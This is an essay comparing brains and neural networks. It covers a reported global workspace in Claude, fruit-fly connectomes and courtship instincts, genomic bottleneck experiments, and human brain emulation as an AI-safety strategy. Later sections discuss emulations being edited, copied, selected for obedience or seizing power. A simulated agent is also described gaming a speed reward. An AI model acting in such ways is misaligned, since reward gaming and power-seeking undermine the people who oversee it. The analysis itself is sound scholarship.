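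The match also stops improving, as it did in vision. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues followed language models through training and found that their likeness to the language network grew mainly while they were learning grammar, then levelled off while they were still gaining knowledge and reasoning skills. This makes sense, since people rely largely on other brain areas for reasoning. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found a similar divergence in reading behaviour, with larger models worse at predicting how long people spend on each word, partly because these models predict rare words and names better than people do.

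Models also need far more text than children do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, while Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, on the order of 100,000 times as much. Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues found that a small model needed only about 100 million words to match the brain's language network nearly as well as it ever would. A model can therefore score high on likeness to the brain after training on about as many words as a child hears, but today's models gained their wider abilities from far more text.

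### A workspace inside Claude

Other researchers look for similarities in how information moves through models and brains. Global workspace theory holds that most of the brain's work happens in specialised processes, outside awareness. A small selection of information enters a shared workspace, which makes it available to all these processes, so the person can report it and reason with it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) reported a similar division in Claude, the language model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic.

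They began by looking for concepts that the model is ready to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the model's internal state at one layer would affect its final state, from which the model predicts words. If *h* is the state at that layer, the lens is

J = average of ∂(final state) / ∂h

The average covers present and later positions in a thousand sample texts, so it reflects what the model tends to output in general rather than in one context. Multiplying *h* by *J* and applying the model's usual step for choosing words gives a list of words that the state tends to produce. The researchers call the small set of active concepts found this way the J-space.

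The model also reasons with these concepts, which is a more important finding than its ability to report them, since the researchers selected them for being reportable. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence, 9 and then 7 appeared in the J-space. In another test, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When questioned, the model identified the passage's language as French and gave the franc instead of the peseta as the country's old currency, but it continued the passage in Spanish. According to Anthropic's summary, when the researchers blocked the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but lost its higher-order abilities.

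Two neuroscientists who developed the brain theory, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, call the finding a landmark. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, also describe several differences:

- In the brain, information enters the workspace in an abrupt, self-sustaining burst of activity called ignition. Later analyses showed the J-space settling on one reading of ambiguous evidence, but nobody has fully demonstrated ignition in the model.
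- The J-space can hold about 25 active concepts, compared with three or four items in human working memory. Many of the 25 overlap, and the researchers now estimate that they amount to about six separate ideas.
- The theory predicts special workspace neurons with long connections. The J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model's processing.
- Loops between brain areas sustain the human workspace. Within a single step, information in Claude moves only forwards through the layers, although each word it writes becomes input for the next step.

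These commentators are experts, but they are not entirely detached. The model's behaviour supports their own theory, and they exchanged several rounds of comments with the team during the work. Anthropic also invited the reviews, according to its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Gurnee and colleagues claim only that the J-space has many of the workspace's functions, and they take no position on whether the model has experiences.

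It is also unclear why the workspace formed. Dehaene and Naccache think it emerged because it is useful for flexible planning. But Claude learned from text written by people, whose reasoning presumably passes through a workspace, and it may have picked up some of that organisation from the text. Finding a similar structure in a network that had never learned from human writing or behaviour would be better evidence that a workspace forms because it is useful for flexible planning.

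### What training and copying can each teach

A trained network can show that certain pressures are enough to produce a given ability or structure. Learning to predict and write text was enough to produce something like a workspace, though nobody designed one. A trained network can also show that a pressure is not enough. Schaeffer and colleagues' networks show that path integration doesn't require grid cells, so anyone explaining the rat's grid cells has to look for further pressures. Trained networks are also much easier to experiment on than brains. Dehaene and Naccache describe swapping one conscious thought for another as a dream for neuroscientists, and Gurnee and colleagues were able to do the equivalent in Claude.

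But showing that a pressure is sufficient doesn't show that it shaped the brain. Höfling and colleagues' best networks matched the visual cortex about equally well despite having learned quite different tasks, so researchers can't infer from a good match which task, if any, shaped the cortex. To find out which solution evolved, they have to measure the animal rather than train more networks. For example, they could combine a connectome of the entorhinal cortex with recordings to test whether rats shift their grid cells' activity in the way the leading model predicts.

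Copying brains could also help explain how children learn from so little data. A language model starts with random weights, but a newborn's brain already has a great deal of structure. Researchers can train networks to find out which kinds of starting structure would reduce the data a learner needs, but they can find out which kind evolution provided only by measuring young brains.

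## Instincts in the fly: wiring, genes and internal state

Genes shape much of the structure of a newborn animal's brain, and many animals can do complicated things before they have had time to learn them. A copy of a brain will have an instinct only if it includes whatever produces that instinct. Researchers can now compare the wiring of male and female fruit flies, which respond very differently to some of the same signals. The comparison suggests that much of the male's instinct to court lies in his wiring. But whether he courts at a given moment also depends on chemical signals that a connectome, or wiring map, leaves out.

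### How much wiring a genome can list

Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* that most animal behaviour is innate. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours of birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and complexity, and a pup raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents. Zador expects that if two species reach the same adult ability, natural selection will usually favour the one that has most of it at birth. Learning is useful when the world changes within an animal's lifetime. A fruit-eating animal might look for trees by instinct, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

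Zador compares evolution to a very slow form of reinforcement learning in which the reward is the number of offspring. Engineers who start from random weights therefore have to replace both evolution and an animal's own learning, which may be one reason language models need so much more text than children do. Zador also concluded that only a machine built much like a brain could match human abilities. The wide range of tasks that today's language models can do is evidence against that conclusion, but it doesn't affect his argument about animals.

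If instincts are innate, the genome has to encode them, but Zador calculated that the human genome is too small to list every connection in a human brain. It has about 3 billion letters, and each can be any of four, which takes 2 bits to record, so it holds about 6 billion bits. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and at least 10¹⁴ connections. Naming the target of one connection takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits, so listing them all would take at least 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

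genome: 3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits

connections: 10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

The list would be about 600,000 times too long, slightly less than the factor of a million that Zador gives. The worm's genome has room for such a list. It holds about 200 million bits, and a table with a yes or no for every pair of the worm's 302 neurons needs only 302² ≈ 91,000. But the genome probably doesn't contain an exact list, since as many as half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age.

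The fly is a borderline case for whether a genome could store a full wiring diagram. By Zador's method, specifying the 25.6 million connections in a male fly's nervous system would take about 440 million bits. The fly's genome has roughly 180 million letters, or 360 million bits, and must also encode the rest of the fly.

These figures limit how many connections a genome can list individually, but a genome can produce more by encoding rules. For example, a rule that connects each neuron to its four nearest neighbours can lay out a grid of any size. The figures also overstate what an instinct requires, because 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits would describe every connection in one person's brain, including those that arose by chance or through experience. A species' instincts have to come from what its genome can hold and whatever a growing animal reliably gets from its surroundings. They may therefore depend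 on a tiny part of the information in a brain scan, but nobody knows which part.

### The genomic bottleneck experiments

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether a small set of numbers could specify a much larger network that works before it has learned anything. They gave each neuron in the large network a label made of binary digits. A small "genomic" network *G* takes the labels of two neurons and computes the strength of the connection between them:

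w(i, j) = G(label of i, label of j)

Running *G* on every pair of connected neurons produces all the weights of the large network. Because *G* has too few numbers of its own to memorise those weights, it has to find rules that generate them. The researchers trained the two networks together by repeating three steps:

1. Train the large network briefly on its task.
2. Train *G* to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as it can.
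3. Replace the large network's weights with the ones that *G* generates.

They then measured how well the large network performed with the generated weights alone. Random guessing would score 10 percent on both tasks.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy before any learning | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
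| Small photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

In the first row, 1,973 numbers generate a network of 636,010 parameters. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to chance, so performance depended on how the weights were arranged. A network that played the video game *BeamRider* performed nearly as well at about 3,500-fold compression as it did uncompressed.

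Compression started the networks further along the usual learning curve but didn't make them learn any faster from there. A network generated for digits even learned to recognise clothing somewhat more slowly than one with random weights.

The method also differs from evolution because its second step writes what the large network has learned into its "genome", and animals can't pass on their learning this way. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge the difference but argue that the overall effect resembles natural selection. Their results are good evidence that compact rules can specify a working network, but much weaker evidence about real genomes, which would have to compress a human brain's wiring hundreds of times further, and for behaviour far more complex than reading digits.

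### Male and female wiring

The fly provides an example of a compact genetic rule. Its cells splice the RNA from two genes, *fruitless* and *doublesex*, differently in males and females, so the two sexes make different proteins. The male form of *fruitless* acts in about 2,000 neurons, and according to *Sexual Dimorphism in the Fly Brain* (Cachero, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2010), it appears to be necessary and sufficient for many aspects of male courtship.

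*Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) maps the brain and nerve cord of one male fly and compares them with existing maps of females. The final version, published in *Cell* in 2026, lists 8,069 types of neuron that look alike in both sexes, 138 that differ in shape, 289 that occur only in males and 71 that occur only in females.

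These differences involve few cells but many connections. Just under 5 percent of the neurons in the male brain are specific to males or shaped differently, but 12 percent have different wiring, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). For females, the figures are under 3 percent and 4 percent. The preprint had given higher figures for different wiring, 18 percent for males and 8 percent for females. Such estimates depend heavily on how researchers separate real differences from errors, especially with so few brains to compare. In the preprint, a statistical test flagged 11 percent of the connections between neurons that look alike in both sexes as different between the sexes, but most of those the team could explain came from faulty tracing or inconsistent cell labels.

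Male and female flies have largely the same sense organs and motor neurons. Most of the differences are in the higher brain, where the same sensory signal can take a different route to the motor neurons in each sex.

| Signal | In females | In males |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Courtship song, relayed by vpoEN neurons | Reaches neurons that open the vaginal plate for mating | Reaches P1 neurons, which promote courtship |
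| Sight of another fly, relayed by LC10a to AOTU008 | AOTU008 lacks the male's extra branches | Extra branches connect AOTU008 to further neurons, including one that descends to the nerve cord |
| cVA, a scent that males secrete | Acts as an aphrodisiac | Promotes aggression, and one pathway inhibits courtship song |

The vpoEN neurons look alike in both sexes, so a researcher comparing only cell shapes would miss this difference. The difference in AOTU008 is easier to spot because the neuron has two additional branches in the male, as *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) shows.

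The untrained simulations of feeding and escape used maps of female flies, so Minnick and colleagues' unsuccessful test of LC10a did not test the male's courtship circuit. Cho and colleagues used the male's wiring, but not to study courtship. Berg and colleagues expect simulations to help show what the differences between the sexes do. Until someone runs those simulations, many of the routes on the map remain predictions from anatomy.

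### The neurons that start courtship

Experiments on living flies provide more direct evidence about P1, a cluster of about 20 neurons on each side of the male brain that combines signals from several senses. Researchers made females in which scattered groups of neurons had developed as they would in a male. Over 80 percent of the females with a male P1 cluster showed some male courtship behavior, such as following another female or extending and vibrating one wing, according to *Behavioral Evolution of Drosophila*. In a separate experiment, researchers put a heat-sensitive channel in selected neurons of males. Males with the channel in P1 courted with no other fly present when warmed above 30°C. *Courtship behavior in Drosophila melanogaster* reports that silencing P1 impairs song and other parts of courtship.

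P1 can therefore start courtship, but it may not be essential. *Molecular and cellular origins of behavioral sex differences* notes that a few of the altered females courted without a male P1 cluster. Headless females can also produce a nearly normal song when experimenters activate neurons in their nerve cord. Females evidently have much of the circuitry for singing, but they need the male forms of both genes and commands from male-specific neurons to produce a proper courtship song. Both sexes therefore share most of the motor pattern for this instinct, and males have extra circuitry that determines when to use it.

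The ability to court is also partly separate from the choice of whom to court. *Sex-determining genes distinctly regulate courtship capability and target preference via sexually dimorphic neurons* reports that *fruitless* and *doublesex* affect the two differently. Stimulating one subset of P1 and related neurons produced more courtship towards females than towards males. A copy could therefore reproduce the actions of courtship but direct them at the wrong flies.

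The male map also offers an explanation for why neurons called vPN1, which respond to song, seem to excite P1 even though they appear to release an inhibitory transmitter. The map shows that vPN1 connects to mAL neurons, which inhibit P1, so vPN1 could let P1 fire by inhibiting mAL. A model built from the connectome would include this indirect effect if it correctly treated each connection as excitatory or inhibitory and had enough background activity in mAL. The 2024 brain model got Phantom wrong because it lacked such background activity.

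### Hunger, mating and hormones

*Neuropeptide F regulates courtship in Drosophila through a male-specific neuronal circuit* describes how a male courts more after going without mating and less after mating with many females. The female may be the same in both cases. Part of this effect reaches P1 through neurons that release dopamine. According to *Cholecystokinin/sulfakinin peptide signaling*, the peptide drosulfakinin inhibits P1 directly, while neuropeptide F inhibits it indirectly by acting on the dopamine neurons. A connectome can show that these neurons are present, but not how much of each chemical they are releasing or how strongly P1 responds to it.

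Hidehiko Inagaki and colleagues measured a similar effect of hunger in 2012. Hungry flies respond to lower concentrations of sugar than fed ones do. They found that hunger increases the release of dopamine onto the fly's sugar-sensing neurons, so more calcium enters these neurons when they detect sugar. The same sugar therefore makes them send a stronger signal to the brain's feeding circuit. In simulations, the experimenter chooses the strength of that signal. Halving the sugar neurons' firing rate in Minnick and colleagues' model silenced the proboscis motor neuron, so a fed fly and a hungry fly could behave differently even with identical synapses.

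Hormones and social contact also affect how a male responds to other flies. *Social experience shapes fighting strategies in Drosophila* cites evidence that group housing and juvenile hormone, whose effect depends on age, together increase the amount of male *fruitless* protein in certain smell neurons. Group housing also makes these neurons more sensitive to pheromones common to both sexes, and group-housed males mate more successfully. So although the gene helps build the male's circuits, its activity can still change after they are complete.

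A Salk Institute study, covered in AZoLifeSciences' *Genetic Toolkit Helps Researchers Map Single Neurons in Fruit Flies* (2026), found that different neurons releasing the neuromodulator octopamine can have opposing effects. To reproduce the fly's internal states, a model would therefore have to specify which neurons release each chemical, when they release it and which cells respond, not just how much of it is in the brain.

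Some inherited differences between the sexes don't appear in the wiring. LHPV6q1 neurons fire at different spontaneous rates in males and females, but Berg and colleagues found no difference in their connections. They also found more than 1,500 neurons that express *fruitless* or *doublesex* but don't visibly differ between the sexes. Some of these may reflect the limits of the method, but in others the genes may change the cell's physiology. Copying such a neuron's connections without its firing properties would lose part of the instinct.

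### Reflexes, drives and learned preferences

A reflex is a fairly fixed response to a stimulus, such as extending the proboscis towards sugar or jumping away from a looming object. There is fairly good evidence that copied wiring can produce reflexes, since untrained models activate many of the right neurons for both of these. But the escape model worked only after Minnick and colleagues added an electrical connection that was missing from their map.

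A drive, such as hunger or the urge to mate, makes an animal seek something, and it rises and falls with the animal's internal state. Drives probably depend partly on wiring. Deutsch and colleagues found that minutes-long changes in a female fly's behaviour were linked to persistent neural activity and to recurrent connections, which can keep signals circulating after a stimulus ends. In males, briefly activating P1 neurons can prolong courtship and aggression even though the P1 neurons soon fall silent. Other neurons, called pCd, stay active and maintain the effect. A connectome would show the loops among such neurons.

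But the circuits also need something to raise and lower the drive, which in a living fly depends on food, mating and hormones. Different drives also compete. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Control of Drosophila Sleep, Courtship, and Feeding Behaviors by Male-Specific P1 Neurons*, studied how P1 neurons affect sleep and feeding as well as courtship. None of the untrained fly models described so far has shown a drive that builds up and subsides. A modeller could add hunger by making the sugar neurons more sensitive the longer the fly goes without eating. The hunger would then come from the modeller's rule unless the model also included the chemistry that makes a fly hungry.

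A learned preference, such as avoiding an odour that once came with a shock, depends on how experience has changed a particular brain. In the fly, many of these changes are in synaptic strength, which synapse counts capture only roughly. The odour avoidance in Minnick and colleagues' model came from simulated training, not from the fly whose brain they had copied. Berg and colleagues leave the traces that experience makes in the wiring to future research. There is therefore weaker evidence that copied wiring preserves learned preferences than that it preserves the other two.

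A single behaviour, such as courtship, can involve wiring, genes and internal state. A male responds to the sight and scent of a female, his urge to mate depends on his recent history, and experience can alter how he courts. Males that lack the male form of the gene *fruitless* don't court if they grew up alone, but they can acquire some courtship behaviour through social experience. It is still reasonable to call courtship an instinct, because normal males can court without that experience. But a copy of a particular male's brain might include some of what he had learned as well as what he had inherited.

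### Training a network to act like a fly

Researchers could also train a network to court. They might reward it for following a simulated female and extending the correct wing, much as FlyGM was trained to walk, first by imitation and then by reward. The network could perform well without any counterpart to P1, dopamine or the urge to mate. Its behaviour would come from the goal the experimenters wrote into the reward and from any fly recordings they trained it to imitate.

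The network might also satisfy the reward in a way its designers hadn't intended. When Shuvaev and colleagues rewarded a simulated cheetah for moving forward quickly, it often learned to tumble on its head or slide on its back. Cheetahs whose networks started from weights generated by a genomic network ran in the conventional way. They also adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by 50 percent, because tumbling and sliding transferred poorly. The genomic network's compact rules seem to have discouraged odd solutions in this task, but the experimenters still chose to reward forward speed.

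Natural selection likewise doesn't give animals the goal of leaving more offspring. It favours flies that do, but a male fly presumably has no concept of offspring. He responds to moving flies, songs and scents, and he will court even with no other fly present if an experimenter warms his P1 neurons. A faithful copy of his brain would inherit these tendencies, including the ones that misfire in a laboratory.

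Imitation could make a trained network behave more like a fly, but only if the training data included the right information. Suppose that males who have gone without mating court in 90 percent of encounters, that recently mated males court in 10 percent, and that the recordings include equal numbers of both. A network that couldn't distinguish between the two kinds of male would do best by courting about half the time, which is wrong for both. If it received each male's mating history, it could learn both rates, but its makers would first have to know that mating history mattered.

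## Emulating a human and keeping the person's values

A copy of a male fly's wiring would probably include much of his instinct to court, but not the chemistry that raises and lowers his urge to mate. People who hope to make AI safer by copying human brains face the same difficulty on a much larger scale. They want the copy to care about what the original cared about, and their argument has three steps:

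1. A person's values depend on the structure and activity of that person's brain.
2. A faithful emulation reproduces whatever in the brain produces the values.
3. The emulation therefore has the person's values.

The argument is fairly convincing for a faithful emulation, but a wiring map alone would not be enough to produce one. Even an accurate copy might not keep its values for long if its owners could speed it up, edit it or choose which copies to run. Trained AI will also probably reach human level before anyone can emulate a human brain.

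### The body's part in values

Values depend on the brain, since injuries and drugs that affect it can change what a person wants. They may also depend on things outside it. Some philosophers think the body is part of the mind, and others think a person's phone can be part of it. In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum (2022) thinks this poses little difficulty for emulation. Anyone able to copy a whole brain could presumably also give it simulated senses, limbs and objects to interact with.

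That is convincing for eyes and legs but less so for glands. The adrenal glands and sex organs release steroids that affect the brain, and Mandelbaum himself cites evidence that testosterone and cortisol predict aggression. An emulation would need a simulated body that supplies such hormones at the right times. Zanichelli and colleagues include such body-wide signals in their account of embodiment. But the body probably doesn't need to be an exact copy. People whose adrenal glands have failed can take replacement hormones and remain recognisably themselves, so a fairly generic supply may preserve most of a person's values.

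### From a wiring map to a mind

Mandelbaum mainly argues against the idea that a person's connectome would be enough to reproduce their mind. A connectome leaves out serotonin, dopamine and the other neuromodulators, which in the worm affect every neuron and synapse. Drugs can quickly make someone calm, excited or sleepy, probably without changing any connections. The same wiring could therefore produce a patient person or a restless one, and Mandelbaum imagines an energetic person whose copy is "a sickly sloth."

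He argues that the copy might lose much more than its temperament. Desire and motivation seem to involve feelings, so a copy that lacks whatever produces those feelings may have no desires and no reason to do anything. On many theories, a mental state is a belief only if it can combine with desires to cause action, so the copy might have no beliefs either. Its builders had hoped to reason with the copy as they would with a person, so that they wouldn't need to understand the brain. Instead they would have a giant calculator that they could neither understand nor control.

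This is a strong argument against copying wiring alone. The untrained fly simulations support part of it, since none has shown a drive that builds up and subsides. The argument is weaker against emulation as Sandberg and Bostrom define it, because their workshop already expected a model to need more than wiring. Mandelbaum anticipates this reply and answers that finer detail requires more measurement and more understanding, and that copying every molecule would be infeasible for the foreseeable future. But a model can represent how much dopamine reaches a synapse without tracking each molecule. Many levels of detail lie between a wiring map and a molecular duplicate, and nobody knows how much detail is needed to preserve a person's values.

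### Copies that might feel nothing

Another objection is that even a perfect copy might not be conscious. Global workspace theory and higher-order thought theory both define consciousness by what a mental state does, so on either theory a computer could in principle be conscious. Higher-order thought theory, for example, holds that a state is conscious when its owner has a thought about it. The philosopher Ned Block has instead defended a biological theory, which ties consciousness to the brain's electrical and chemical mechanisms.

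One of Block's arguments uses an experiment that George Sperling published in 1960. People briefly saw three rows of four letters. When a cue picked out one row after the letters vanished, they could report three or four letters from it, whichever row it was. Without a cue, they could report only three or four letters in total. Block infers that they had consciously seen all twelve but could access only a few, so being conscious of something is not the same as being able to report it. A workspace theorist can reply that every letter was briefly available, until the viewer's capacity to report ran out.

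Mandelbaum doesn't endorse the biological theory but considers it one of the few serious candidates. *Biostasis*, a research roadmap on preserving and potentially reviving people, describes a related view. On this view, an emulation's parts would have to interact physically as a brain's parts do, which might require neuromorphic hardware, chips with circuits that behave like nerve cells.

If the biological theory is right, a perfect emulation on an ordinary computer would feel nothing. But its internal states would cause the same actions as the person's did, so it would still keep promises and argue for its political opinions. Whether to call these unfelt states "desires" matters a great deal to someone who hopes to survive by being uploaded, but much less to someone who wants to know how the copy will behave.

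### Whether preserved tissue holds memories

Many values, such as loyalty to a friend or a conviction formed in a war, come from experience. To copy them, researchers would have to find the traces of that experience in dead tissue. Some evidence suggests that the traces survive there. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until their brain activity stops, and the patients keep their long-term memories, so those memories don't depend on continuous activity.

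*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 312 neuroscientists. Some specialized in engrams, the physical traces of memories, and the rest had contributed to a conference on computational neuroscience.

| Question | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| Do long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths? | 70.5% agreed |
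| Could someone in theory read at least one non-trivial memory from a static snapshot of a brain, including its biomolecules? | 45.6% agreed, 32.1% disagreed |
| How likely is a well-preserved brain to retain enough information to decode at least some memories? | Median 41% |
| How likely is it that a preserved brain's structure could in theory yield a successful emulation? | Median about 40% |

The answers clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent, so the 41 percent is not a typical opinion. At least about a quarter of the respondents must have agreed that memories are mainly in the connections but did not agree that a snapshot would reveal one. When asked what else might be necessary, 46.5 percent chose recordings of changing neural activity.

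The survey is useful evidence of disagreement, but the exact percentages may not represent the field. Only 12 percent of the engram specialists and 7 percent of the others responded, and the European Biostasis Foundation, one of the authors' institutions, has an interest in brain preservation. The questions also differ from what an emulation requires. Decoding one memory is a much lower standard than preserving everything that shaped a person's values, but an emulator only has to copy whatever stores a memory, not decode it.

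### Whose values the copy would have

The conclusion that a copy has the person's values also assumes that only one person was copied. A species-generic emulation, which Schons expects to come first, might have typical human drives, such as hunger or a need for company, but it wouldn't have any particular person's commitments. Pooling data from many people could also produce combinations that wouldn't work in anyone's brain, as the simulations of the crab's stomach circuit suggest.

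Even an accurate copy of a person would raise a problem with values that refer to oneself. If a woman wants to stay in her house and bring up her children, her copy would want the same house and the same children, and the two would conflict. A wish for less suffering in the world would not cause this conflict. Copying would also preserve jealousy, prejudice and the desire for power, so a copy with human values would not necessarily be morally good.

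### Learning after the scan

Values change with experience, so a copy needs the rules by which the brain changes as well as the brain's state when scanned. Most brain models leave out long-term changes in synapses. These changes are hard to measure because the microscopes that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue, so researchers can't follow the same synapses for weeks. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might behave correctly on its first day and then develop into someone the original would never have become.

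Eth (2017) is more optimistic in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, arguing that small errors in an emulation may be tolerable because brains are resilient to small disturbances. This may be true of basic abilities, since some people can still speak and reason after losing a lot of brain tissue. Temperament seems more fragile. The drugs and hormones in Mandelbaum's examples change mood and aggression without destroying any neurons, so an emulation might be articulate and still have the wrong motives.

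### Running at high speed

Eth reports that Hanson thinks emulations might generally run about a thousand times as fast as people, and sometimes a million times. At a thousand times human speed, an emulation would live through a thousand years in one calendar year. If a colleague outside took a minute to answer a question, the emulation would wait nearly 17 hours. No person has lived that long or in that kind of isolation, so the original's behaviour over a normal lifetime is weak evidence of what the copy would want by the end of the year.

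Such speeds are far from possible today. Brain models often update every tenth of a millisecond, so at a thousand times human speed each update would have to finish within a tenth of a microsecond. Light travels only 30 metres in that time, so the emulation would have to fit in a small space or its parts would have to exchange signals much less often. Early emulations will probably run at human speed or slower, which would give their makers time to notice changes in the emulations' values.

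### Editing

Engineers could modify an emulation far more easily than a living brain, and it could modify itself. Eth acknowledges that every modification risks changing the emulation's values, but expects emulations to avoid becoming people they don't want to be. This is a real safeguard only if they can predict what an edit will do. It's also less effective against a long series of small edits. If each edit had a 99 percent chance of leaving a certain value intact, and the risks were independent, the chance that it survived 100 edits would be

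0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

An emulation has one protection that a living person lacks. Its makers can save a copy before each change, run the saved version later and ask whether it approves of its successor. But this only works if whoever controls the computer wants an honest answer. An employer could edit an emulated worker to be more obedient, and might delete the version that objects.

### Selection among copies

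The values of a population of emulations could change even if no individual's values did. Suppose that half of the first emulations love work and the other half want time with their families. If employers double the number of the first kind every month and the number of the second kind every two months, then after a year there are 2¹² = 4,096 copies of each emulation that loves work and 2⁶ = 64 copies of each of the others. Those that love work then make up more than 98 percent of the population.

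The choice of whom to scan matters for the same reason. Eth expects early emulations to be more ethical than average, because people would rather upload someone better than themselves than someone worse, and public debate would probably influence the choice. He admits that unscrupulous people might pay for their own scans, and that market forces could later outweigh any preference for ethical people. Current ways of mapping synapses destroy the brain, so early candidates would presumably be dying, already dead or unusually willing to risk their lives for the project.

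### Three accounts of a society of emulations

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes an economy in which renting an emulation costs less than hiring a person. Firms copy the most productive workers so often that most emulations descend from a few hundred people, and wages fall towards the cost of running the hardware. Many copies exist only for a few hours to finish a task. By choosing whom to copy, employers also determine how common different human traits are among emulations. According to Eth, Hanson expects most emulations to be smarter, more patient and more focused on work than most people today. Hanson also sees weaker evidence that they would be more law-abiding and better prepared for disasters.

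In a 2010 paper, Carl Shulman argued that selection could favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. A copy might accept deletion after finishing its work because others with the same goals would carry on. The group could also limit drift in its members' values by returning them to an earlier saved state, although this would prevent them from learning from moral mistakes. Shulman thought that such groups might override everyone else's values, but that the trust within them could also help solve global coordination problems.

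Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg paid more attention to computer security in their 2013 paper. They argued that emulation is comparatively safe if owners can protect their computers, but could destabilise international politics if attackers can easily steal computing time and run large numbers of copies on other people's machines. They also suggested that emulation would be safer if it arrived early, while computers are slower, because its effects would be more gradual.

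All three accounts describe a technology that doesn't exist, so they are better for identifying pressures than for predicting outcomes. Eckersley and Sandberg's concern depends least on guesses about how emulations would behave, because software theft is already a familiar problem, though here the stolen software would be a person. Hanson's predictions require more assumptions, including a long period in which emulations are cheap and designed AI can't do their jobs.

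### Two transitions or one

Eth compares emulation with "de novo" AI, which programmers design from scratch. He considers emulation safer, partly because it already contains compassion and other human values, whereas designers would have to work out how to specify such values and make a machine adopt them. Psychologists could also screen an emulation for antisocial tendencies. People would have more time to stop a dangerous emulation than a dangerous designed system, because a brain is hard to improve quickly.

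Nick Bostrom had objected to this in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that designed AI isn't limited by brain architecture, so it will eventually become more powerful than any emulation. Developing emulation first would therefore mean two dangerous transitions, while developing designed AI first might mean only one. Eth replies that emulation could make the later transition less dangerous. Fast, intelligent and ethical emulations could do much of the safety research and give a designed AI far more feedback on human values than living people have time to provide.

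The disagreement is easier to follow with symbols. Let *r* be the risk of catastrophe from the arrival of emulation, *d* the risk from designed AI if people build it without emulations, and *d′* the risk if emulations help. Developing emulation first is safer only if

1 − (1 − r)(1 − d′) < d

If, for illustration, *r* is 5 percent and *d* is 20 percent, the emulations would have to reduce the risk from designed AI to below about 16 percent to make up for the risk they add. That might be achievable, but research towards emulation could also produce a partial copy first. Eth agrees with Bostrom that this would be the most dangerous outcome, because such a system might be as messy as a brain without having a person's values. If *d′* were 10 percent, emulation first would carry a total risk of 14.5 percent. If there were also a one in four chance of getting a partial copy first, and a 40 percent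 risk of catastrophe in that case, the total would rise to about 21 percent, slightly worse than designing AI without emulations.

Eth's argument that none of the 7 billion beings with human-level intelligence has taken over the world is weak, because none of them could make a million loyal copies of themselves or think a thousand times faster than everyone else. Eth relies on the speed of emulations to make them good safety researchers, so he can't ignore it when considering whether one might seize power. Many people have become cruel or reckless after gaining much less power, and an earlier screening test would not necessarily reveal who would.

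His comparison is also dated. In 2017, writing human values into a machine looked like the main alternative to copying them from a brain. Today's language models learn much about human values from text and human feedback. This reduces the advantage of emulation, because designers no longer have to start by defining fairness in code. It doesn't make trained AI safe, though, because a model can describe fairness well without being guided by it.

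### What a human emulation would take

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than a thousand times as many as a mouse's. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging all of it at a resolution of 10 nanometres would produce 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes of data. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to see synapses is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the whole. It contains about 16,000 cells, and the first release included only 104 that people had proofread.

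Proofreading took experts over 3.5 hours per neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would need

86 billion × 3.5 ≈ 300 billion hours

or about 150 million years of full-time work. Even the eightyfold saving that Schons attributes to the tracing tool PATHFINDER would leave nearly 2 million. A human connectome therefore requires almost complete automation, which he and many others in the field expect before long. The physical work would still need a facility on the scale of a semiconductor factory, with thousands of microscopes running in parallel.

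Measuring brain activity is even harder. During brain surgery, researchers can record up to about 100 neurons at once with a single probe, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Eth thinks emulation will need tiny probes throughout the brain to measure processes inside living cells. Zanichelli and colleagues expect human-scale models to rely largely on structural data to infer how neurons behave, which nobody can yet do reliably.

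Researchers at Fudan University have simulated 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors. They had no human connectome, so they inferred the connections from an MRI scan of one author's brain. The model had 47.8 trillion synapses, fewer than a third of the estimated number in the human neocortex alone, and ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. After fitting, its predicted ratings of emotional pictures correlated with people's actual ratings at 0.655. This shows that computers can run a network with about as many neurons as a human brain, but an MRI scan is far too coarse to capture the synapses that might hold a person's values.

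### Published dates

Estimates of when human emulation will arrive differ by many decades. Mandelbaum reports that Sandberg's 2014 model gave a 50 percent chance by 2064. The neuroscientists in Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues' survey were generally less hopeful, while Schons offers an explicitly optimistic schedule.

| Estimate | Small animal | Mouse | Human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sandberg, 2014 | Not given | Not given | 50% chance by 2064 |
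| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, median | About 2045 (worm) | About 2065 | About 2125 |
| Schons, optimistic | 2029–2034 (fly or larval fish) | 2030s | Late 2040s |

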